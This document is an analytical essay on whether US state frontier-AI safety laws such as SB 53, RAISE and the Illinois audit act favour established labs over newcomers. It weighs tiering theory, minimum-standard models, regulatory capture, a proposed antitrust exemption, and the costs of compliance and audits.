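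Suppose a framework costs each developer $5 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm at a large lab but $1 million at a small one. Covering both labs costs $10 million and prevents $51 million of harm, a net benefit of $41 million. Covering only the large lab costs $5 million and prevents $50 million, a net benefit of $45 million. Exempting the small lab is worthwhile because its compliance costs more than the harm it prevents.

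Brock and Evans assumed that regulators tax harmful activity, that collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and that firms differ in their access to some scarce resource, such as good managers. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that their regulator can also tell what type each firm is. In Kaplow's model the regulator sees only how much a firm produces, and the case for exemptions becomes less clear. Some firms shrink to qualify, and harmful activity moves to exempt firms. Even a higher compliance cost does not necessarily justify a larger exemption. Kaplow adds that fines and lawsuits may deter small firms less, because they often cannot pay.

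The danger from an AI model does not depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model as capable of helping with a biological weapon as one from Google. If the small lab's framework in the example prevented $20 million of harm instead of $1 million, covering both labs would give a net benefit of $60 million, and exempting the small lab would be a mistake. Tiering theory strongly supports sparing companies that build products on other developers' models, but gives weaker support for sparing a company with a frontier model and few customers. The exemption helps that company compete whether or not it is justified.

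### What a minimum standard does to the leading firm

A rule can also hurt a firm that already exceeds it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that first choose the quality of their products, at a fixed cost that rises with quality, and then compete on price. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality. Firms choose very different levels of quality, because similar products would lead to a price war.

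Ronnen adds a minimum standard between the two firms' quality levels. The weaker firm must improve to meet it. The leading firm then improves too, to set its product apart from its rival's, but not by enough to restore the old gap. With a smaller gap, the firms compete harder on price, so prices fall relative to quality and customers gain. According to Garella's (2003) summary in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, the leading firm's profit falls, while the weaker firm's rises if the standard is not too high.

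Lutz (2005), in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, gives formulas for a version of this model with two firms. If *h* is the leading firm's quality and *l* the weaker firm's, the leading firm's profit is

4*T*²*h*²(*h* − *l*)/(4*h* − *l*)² − *bh*².

*T* is the most that any customer would pay per unit of quality, and *b* determines how much quality costs. The first part is revenue, which falls to zero when *h* and *l* are equal. If two firms have the same costs and a standard forces the weaker one to improve by 25%, the formulas imply the following changes.

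| | Leading firm | Weaker firm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.8% | +25% |
| Price per unit of quality | −4.5% | −4.5% |
| Profit | −8.0% | −6.2% |

In this version, the weaker firm gains only if the standard is less than 1% above that firm's original quality. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a standard hurts the leader than to the claim that it helps the challenger.

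The challenger does no better if firms compete by choosing how much to supply instead of setting prices. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard then reduces total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, show that both firms lose profit. Competition is less intense in this case, so firms have less need to differentiate their products and a standard has less to correct. Napel and Oldehaver note that such a model can represent firms that build capacity first and set prices later. That may suit AI labs, which have to secure chips and data centres well in advance.

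Garella's own model includes differences in style and brand as well as quality. The leading firm responds to the standard by lowering its quality, and its profit still falls. Garella also finds that when customers are unsure how good a new firm's product is, a standard can help the newcomer even if its product already met it, because customers can rule out anything below the standard. A start-up exempt from the framework laws cannot offer customers that reassurance unless it writes a framework anyway.

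Critics can find support in this literature too. In Lutz's main example, one firm's costs are 50% higher than the other's for any given quality. A standard set at about twice the quality of the lower-quality product lets the low-cost firm drive out its rival and raise its own profit about 23-fold. A lab that has already paid for its safety staff and tests resembles the low-cost firm. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* that a high-quality firm can get the regulator to set a weaker standard by committing to its quality first. Several leading labs published their safety frameworks before legislators acted.

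If Ronnen's result applies to AI, a lab known for safety could lose some of its distinction once its rivals have to improve. That would happen only if customers will pay for safety and the law raises it. But a careless rival could satisfy the state acts with a thin framework. Disclosure might help the safer lab, since customers could compare its assessments with its competitors'. Established labs probably lose little this way under the present laws, but they would lose more if legislators added minimum safety standards.

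### Rules that can benefit the companies they bind

A company may gain from a rule without keeping anyone out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the revenue from one product. A general-purpose developer first invests in an AI model's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a firm that adapts the model for hospitals, then adds its own investment and sells the product. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the resulting revenue, so both invest too little in safety.

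In the paper's basic example, the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, and without regulation each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires 0.4 units in the final product and puts the duty on the specialist alone, the developer earns slightly more by contributing nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway. The product ends up less safe than without the rule, an effect that Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

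Rules on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 units of safety and the final product must reach 1, total safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Neither company would invest that much on the other's promise alone, since each could profit by breaking its word, but regulation makes the promises credible.

The state acts put their duties on developers, and in Laufer and colleagues' model a rule on the developer alone does not backfire. The model also makes a lab's support for a law weaker evidence of a moat, because a regulated company can benefit when the rule makes others do their share. But the two companies in the model are partners, and the paper leaves competition between several developers to future work, so its result cannot show whether SB 53 helps Anthropic against an entrant.

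### The risk of writing a detailed framework

Framework laws hold each developer to its own safety framework, so labs that wrote long, specific frameworks before the laws passed have more commitments they could breach than rivals with short ones.

Suppose one lab's framework contains 40 specific promises and another's contains five. If each promise has a 5% chance of being broken each year, and every breach brings California's maximum fine, the first lab should expect to pay $2 million a year and the second $250,000. Few breaches would bring the maximum, and both sums are small for a company with billions in revenue. An official finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules could do more damage, especially to a lab that advertises its caution. The Illinois audits will make such findings more likely, because the auditor must explain any material deviation.

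Vague promises are also harder to break. A lab that promises to test its models every four months is in breach if it tests them a month late, while one that promises to test them "regularly" probably is not. This gives a careful lab a reason to commit to less in writing. Anthropic's decision to keep its voluntary policy separate from its statutory framework fits this incentive, although the company may have had other reasons.

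This burden falls on established labs, as the defenders say, but the labs can reduce it by editing their frameworks. A lab can remove its riskiest promises if it is willing to justify the changes in public and risk some criticism. A lab that has run its tests for three years also knows which deadlines it tends to miss, while a company writing its first framework has to guess. Wiener's office stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, so labs mostly risk fines and bad publicity.

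More specific legal requirements would reduce the advantage of having a vague framework. Anthropic has called for developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, which would expose its large competitors to the same risk. Requiring more detail would also make a first framework more expensive for a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold.

### Whether the threshold only postpones the burden

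Critics reply that a company hoping to compete with OpenAI must also hope to earn far more than $500 million a year, so its investors have to plan for the full duties. On this view, start-ups avoid those duties only while they pose no threat to the leading labs.

Research on other industries gives this reply some support. *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, says that tiering can increase the net benefit of regulation but can also discourage small firms from growing. A Cato Institute research brief makes the same point about costs that rise with firm size. A 2024 Fortune article by the same researchers reports that American firms with around 500 employees spend about 47% more per employee on compliance than small firms do, and 18% more than large ones. Those figures cover regulation of every kind, so they are weak evidence of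 the size of the effect in AI.

The compute threshold may protect newcomers for even less time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that critics of SB 1047 expected its fixed compute threshold to cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. The same could happen under the present acts, though a company that crosses only the compute threshold has only the short list of duties.

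Postponing the full duties until a company reaches $500 million in revenue reduces their burden. If the duties cost $10 million a year, they would take half of a company's revenue at $20 million but only 2% at $500 million. For an investor who sees a one-in-five chance of the company reaching that threshold in five years and uses a 15% discount rate, the first year's $10 million is equivalent to a cost of about $1 million today.

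A successful company may not stay near the $500 million revenue threshold for long. According to Amodei's 2025 statement, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

The exemption helps two kinds of newcomer least. A new lab inside a rich corporate group gets no postponement, because its affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, but its parent can probably afford the cost. An independent lab whose revenue slowly grows past $500 million while it is still losing money has a stronger complaint, because it would have the same duties as Google and much less money to pay for them.

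## The case that established labs gain by shaping the rules

A third group of critics wants stricter regulation than the state acts provide. They think an established lab gains by helping to write a modest law based on what it already does, because that law replaces a tougher one. In their view, the main loser is the public rather than newcomers, because the tougher law would have protected the public better.

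Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to "leave the solution to Anthropic and Open AI". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, also in The New Republic, compares the labs with oil companies. Before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, a few European producers published plans to cut oil and gas output, apparently because they feared governments would force them to. Governments never did, and the companies abandoned most of the plans. Throughout, they lobbied against climate laws they disliked.

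The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made an early version of the argument. Its director, Sarah Myers West, noticed that OpenAI asked for regulation only of artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which excluded everything it was selling at the time. This objection applies less to the state acts, because their compute threshold covers models already on the market.

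In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 in July 2024 and later endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. Lansing concludes that the company does not want to lose control of regulation. The article also quotes Anthropic's filing to go public, in which the company warns investors that the rules it advocates could raise its compliance burden and slow its growth "relative to competitors". This is weak evidence against a moat, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings.

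### Which bills became law

The best evidence for this view is a comparison by CSIS of six state bills with the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS found that modest bills resembling industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed.

Six bills are a small sample, however. Three became law, SB 1047 failed, and Michigan's and Massachusetts's were still pending when the comparison ended in June 2026. Massachusetts's bill is about as light as California's and had not passed, while Illinois passed a bill with a yearly audit.

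No later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed both provisions. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped deployment bans because industry opposed them and because they seemed too prescriptive.

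New York is the clearest case of a mild law displacing a stricter one. After the legislature passed its own bill, the governor negotiated amendments that adopted California's definitions and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards California's text once it was settled. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York's audit requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". If the requirement had already gone by June 2025, as MultiState reported, those later negotiations cannot explain its removal.

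SB 1047 fits the theory less well. Newsom vetoed it a year before signing SB 53, so the milder law did not displace it. To show displacement, critics need to point to a stricter bill that would otherwise have passed, and the only good candidate is in New York.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, although three technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) opposed its audit requirement as premature. A lab that wanted only the weakest possible law would have had little reason to endorse the bill. But the audit checks a developer against its own framework, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that several labs' promises are too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The center wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework, which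 would take that choice away from the labs.

Illinois also shows that one state can build on another's mild law. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, could prevent this. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, combined duties like those in the state acts with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. If Congress had passed it, no state could have followed Illinois with a stricter law during those years. A lab worried about tougher state laws would gain far more from such a bill than from SB 53.

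### Anthropic's proposal and SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a recommendation for lawmakers in 2025, while legislators were debating the main state bills. The table compares CSIS's account of the framework with SB 53.

| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Only the largest developers | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
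| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Security measures, such as protecting model weights | No | Yes, as part of the framework |

Anthropic's proposal and California's SB 53 have the same core, but SB 53 goes further. CSIS ranks the proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine texts it compares, and was surprised that the proposal left out security. SB 53 also requires incident reporting and regular reviews of the framework, which CSIS lists among the measures that most bills contain but the proposal does not necessarily include.

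The similarity between the texts does not prove that Anthropic wrote California's law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. One of its co-authors, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, was also a vice chair in the group that drafted the EU code. CSIS describes the rules as evolving together, with many of the same academics, campaigners and companies taking part in each process. This shared participation is milder than capture, but it still gives the labs a lot of influence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on nearly every text.

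### Influence without bribery

A company can influence a law without paying anyone, by deciding which questions legislators discuss, controlling what they know about the technology, and supplying the experts who explain it.

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about these methods with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in the EU and Britain. The team contacted nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

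| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the closest match to what happened with safety frameworks. One think tank expert said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A legislator can quickly turn such a document into a bill. Starting with the question of which models should be allowed on the market at all would take much longer and lead to a different law.

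OpenAI has also offered Congress a starting text for federal law. It published a blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In October, Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill, according to a Politico report that Lansing cites. The bill would let the government block a model's release if there were an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people. This power is stronger than any in the state acts, but a regulator would seldom have grounds to use it.

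Information management means choosing what outsiders learn. Experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies publicise examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary. Framework laws slightly reduce this advantage by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The labs' technical knowledge is the hardest channel of influence to close, because good regulation needs it. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics. The staffer also thought that adding technical experts to congressional offices makes the most extreme regulation less likely. This effect can be good or bad, since some extreme proposals may have deserved to fail.

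Wei and colleagues count something as regulatory capture only if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. By that standard, most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Another argued that AI companies were not yet seeking moats because they had not made their products commercially successful. That argument is out of date, given how fast Anthropic's revenue grew in 2025.

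The former staffer also described a motive that combines the second and third views of the laws. A large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to match them while it avoids investing more in compliance. Under the state acts, those competitors are other large developers.

The interviews took place before any of the three state acts passed, and the researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts. The study is good evidence of how experts think influence works, but it cannot show that a lab changed a particular clause.

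### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release and probably get most of its money from industry.

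Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, as Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody had yet said how it would enforce these standards. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on the subject failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

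The labs' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but FINRA works under federal supervision. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published a proposal for a similar supervised body for AI. Without supervision, the three companies could set a standard that suits them, and no public official could reject it.

The labs' authority could also affect how the state acts work. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. If the authority writes the first standards for certifying auditors, courts and state officials may treat its work as the accepted practice. The labs would have helped define the test they must pass. Illinois could reduce this risk by publishing its own guidance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends such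 guidance for a different reason, to help auditors develop their methods.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, so two labs that agreed to delay a dangerous model might break the law even if they acted for safety. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A parallel House proposal, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith and coordinate delays meant only to reduce those risks.

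The Senate bill's safeguards, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, would require companies to notify the Justice Department's antitrust chief in writing and allow a court to stop conduct that harmed competition. Google endorsed the bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

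AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". A lawsuit filed in September already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

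Supporters have a reasonable case for the narrow version. An article in Just Security argues that legal uncertainty discourages labs from warning each other about threats quickly, and that Congress solved a similar problem for cybersecurity in 2015. It is less clear whether the labs need a new law for this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about this, and one position it offered them was that existing law can already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion.

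Supporters name adversarial distillation as one of the threats. In this practice, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Labs have security reasons to stop this, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation is also a cheap way for a rival to catch up, so an exemption that lets the leaders work together against it could directly protect their market position, unlike a duty to publish a framework. The effect of a coordinated delay is less certain. Companies outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, as Amodei says he would want, but customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for current ones.

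### Whether the law keeps a practice in place

Even if the state acts merely copy what labs already do, their defenders have a good argument that the laws make those practices harder to abandon. A company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a legal duty lasts until legislators repeal it. The oil companies' climate plans support this argument, because no law required the companies to keep to them.

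In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that developers more generally have "backslid on safety commitments" over the past year.

The example also shows that SB 53 stops a large lab from giving up its framework altogether, but not from weakening it. SB 53 had been in force since 1 January when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law requires a large developer to have a framework and follow it, but not to promise a pause. Anthropic had made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept separate from its statutory framework. A company can also remove promises from the statutory framework if it publicly justifies the change.

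In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced the company to do this, and that another developer might have released the model.

Current practice may also not be good enough to preserve. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The best company scored 34%. A law based on such practices may stop them from getting worse without making them adequate.

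ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a stronger form of codification, in which a federal regulator would use evidence from industry, government and independent researchers to set minimum standards that could never be lowered. Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) likewise proposes that Congress create an expert agency, which would also make legislators less dependent on the labs for technical advice.

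If a regulator bases its minimum standard on the best current practice and can never lower it, the rule could create the moat that some critics fear, because each improvement by a leading lab may become a permanent cost for every company covered. A lab might also hesitate to try a demanding safeguard if it could not drop it later. Exempting small developers would help, but a safety regulator would least want to exempt those with little revenue and a very capable model.

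### How labs can gain without a moat

A lab can gain from shaping a law even if compliance costs don't keep anyone out of the market. Suppose a strict law would cost an established lab $200 million a year and a newcomer $50 million, mostly through delays to new models. A mild law would cost the lab $5 million and exempt the newcomer.

In an example with invented figures, a lab that does nothing faces a 40% chance of a strict law and a 60% chance of no law. If it helps pass a mild law, the chance that a strict one replaces it is only 10%.

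| | Lab does nothing | Lab helps to pass the mild law |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's expected yearly cost | $80 million | $24.5 million |
| Newcomer's expected yearly cost | $20 million | $5 million |

The lab saves $55.5 million a year on average by supporting regulation. The newcomer saves $15 million, which makes entry easier even though the lab acted entirely in its own interest.

Whether the public loses depends on how much harm the strict law would have prevented. If it would prevent $500 million of harm a year and the mild law $50 million, the lab's lobbying reduces the expected harm prevented from $200 million to $95 million. That $105 million loss is larger than the $70.5 million the two companies save, so it would count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. If the strict law would prevent only $200 million of harm, the loss is $15 million, which is less than the companies save,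 so the lab's self-interested lobbying leaves society better off.

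## What compliance costs, from publishing a framework to pre-release approval

The cheapest duty in the state acts is the transparency report that every frontier developer must publish with a new model. Developers below the revenue threshold need to include only a few basic facts. If one employee spent a 40-hour week on the report at $200 an hour, it would cost $8,000, which is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model. Large frontier developers have more expensive duties, and a rule requiring approval before release could cost them far more than those do.

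### Writing a framework and reporting to the state

Besides the framework and the regular reports to the state, California requires a large frontier developer to give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously and to update them each month on its response. If the company redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. Most of this is work for lawyers, policy staff and a few researchers.

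Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in June 2025, would take a company 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the first year would require the time of between half and one and a half employees. At an assumed $200 an hour, compliance would cost $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 in each later year.

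These figures came from language models, not companies. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several leading models to read the bill and estimate the hours. Three months earlier, Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had used a similar method on a proposed federal reporting rule, telling each model to act as a compliance officer. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, so the highest estimate was about four times the lowest. Rinehart calls such estimates "heroic" and offers them as a "gut check". They can't support much more than that, because language models learn from public documents, and few of those record how long compliance staff actually spend on a rule.

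The June 2025 bill was also more burdensome than the amended act. Rinehart lists third-party audits, five years of detailed testing records and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models among its duties. New York later dropped the audits and the ban, so the estimate probably overstates the remaining paperwork. It may also omit some work, because the amended act requires a disclosure statement that Rinehart doesn't list.

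The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule under President Biden's executive order on AI. It would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. That averages about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five.

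Three trade groups told the bureau that its figure was far too low, though they have a reason to give high estimates, just as an agency that wants its rule adopted has a reason to give low ones. Rinehart also reports an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company rather than a frontier lab. At $200 an hour, Wan's range is 2,850 to about 4,080 hours, roughly nine to twelve times the bureau's figure for 15 companies.

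The evidence for Rinehart's conclusion that governments systematically underestimate these costs is mixed. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was below the bureau's, and Grok's was close to it. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which Rinehart cites, found large errors in both directions. One agency had underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated a burden by more than 12 million hours.

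Company accounts are unlikely to show how much compliance costs. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, point out that accounting standards do not require a company to report compliance costs separately when they are too small to be material. The costs can then be included in research or administrative spending. For a lab with billions of dollars in revenue, half a million dollars of paperwork is well below the amount that investors would need to know about.

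### What an audit costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figures for audits and describes four levels of assurance. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's confidential information, take less on trust and can detect more kinds of failure.

| Level of assurance | Length | What the auditor can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
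| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | At least several months | Differences between written policy and actual practice in the areas examined | About $1 million or more |
| High | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
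| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures and say that the price depends on the scope of the work. In January 2026 nobody could yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels, so the estimates for those levels are for a service that did not exist. Automation might make audits cheaper over time, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for their tests. Brundage and colleagues argue for making such audits normal, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the price.

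The Illinois audit does not exactly match any of the four levels. An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, and an auditor at the limited level cannot reliably tell whether a company does what its documents promise. This suggests the moderate level and a price of at least $1 million. But a moderate audit also includes repeating some of the company's own tests and trying to break its safeguards, which Illinois does not require. An audit based mainly on records and staff interviews could cost less.

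*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews that check only whether a company follows its own framework, which is close to what the Illinois audits do. The cheapest version it describes uses one of the Big Four accounting firms, looks mainly at public documents and organisation charts, and takes the framework as written. A more ambitious version adds internal reports, staff interviews and a firm that specialises in testing models. Illinois auditors see unredacted documents and assess internal controls, so their audits will have to go further than the cheapest version.

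The auditor's fee is only part of the expense. Managers must also negotiate the terms, staff must give interviews, and lawyers must decide what the auditor may see. If the records are scattered across teams, the work takes longer and the fee rises. Homewood and colleagues note that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, and warn that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies. Illinois avoids this problem for now by requiring audits only of large frontier developers.

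Audits can also leak secrets. An insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. A lab can reduce the danger by keeping documents on its premises, as Illinois allows, and by logging which files the auditor opens. This risk is probably greater for the leading labs than for newcomers, because the leaders have more valuable secrets.

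Some labs would pay for audits without the Illinois law. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Illinois requirement begins a year later. If one auditor can do both jobs, the state law will add less than the full price of an audit.

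### The bill for a large company and a small one

The highest estimate of first-year compliance work under RAISE is 2,810 hours, which would cost $562,000 at $200 an hour. Adding a $1 million audit brings the total to about $1.56 million. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, but 3% of a $50 million budget.

The $200 hourly rate is an assumption. It is about twice the $100.61 that California used for lawyers in the official estimate for its privacy rules, and more than the $148 that Rinehart gives as the market rate for a cybersecurity consultant. The table's low case uses the $56.40 average wage from California's estimate and the cheapest audit. The high case uses $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's article, which is for contract software engineers, and assumes that "several million" dollars for continuous auditing means $5 million.

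| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,070 | 2,810 | 2,810 |
| Rate per hour | $56.40 | $200 | $395 |
| Audit | $300,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Total for the first year | $0.36 million | $1.56 million | $6.11 million |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Share of a $50 million budget | 0.7% | 3% | 12% |

The totals may double-count a little work because the RAISE bill included audits when the language models estimated the hours needed to comply with it. The totals also exclude state fees in New York and Illinois, since nobody yet knows how large they will be.

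A 3% cost would be a real disadvantage for a start-up, and 12% would be a serious one. But the state acts don't require a framework or an audit from an independent start-up below the revenue threshold, so it would face these costs only if legislators lowered the threshold or customers insisted on the same documents. For companies subject to the full duties, the middle estimate is at most 0.3% of revenue, and the share falls as they grow.

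Wu and Liu show why a revenue threshold matters so much. They simulate two companies whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The smaller company, with $2 million in revenue, sees its operating margin fall from 13% to -7%. The larger one, which they call a tech giant, has $20 million in revenue, and its margin falls from 22% to 20%. The arithmetic is sound, but both companies are tiny by the standards of frontier AI. The same $400,000 increase would reduce the margin of a company with $500 million in revenue by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

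Compliance costs look even smaller next to training costs. Both SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE covered models that cost more than about $100 million to train, and $1.56 million is 1.6% of that. In the entry model used earlier, where reaching the frontier costs $2 billion, an added $1.56 million would keep out fewer than one in a thousand would-be entrants. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, or $1.56 million about every 12 minutes.

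### Tests, safeguards and security

One or two employees could not test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and protect its weights from theft, so the RAISE estimate makes sense mainly as the cost of paperwork. Carrying out a serious framework costs more, and how much of that cost comes from the law depends on what the law requires.

SB 53 compels surprisingly little of it directly, because it holds a company only to what the company's own framework promises.

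| Activity | What SB 53 requires of a large frontier developer | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Describe its risk thresholds and how it assesses them; summarise its assessments of each new model | Which tests to run, and how thoroughly |
| Building safeguards | Describe how it responds to the results | How strong the safeguards must be |
| Securing model weights | Describe how it protects unreleased weights | How skilled an attacker it prepares for |
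| Delaying a release | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Whether to wait, and for how long |

A new company could keep its legal costs down by promising only a few basic tests. The limited audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme gives a rough idea of what one round of testing costs, because it includes tests for dangerous abilities and some attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer that bought a similar service for four models, at $300,000 to $600,000 each, would spend $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. A lab that runs its own tests may pay less for each one but has to employ the specialists all year.

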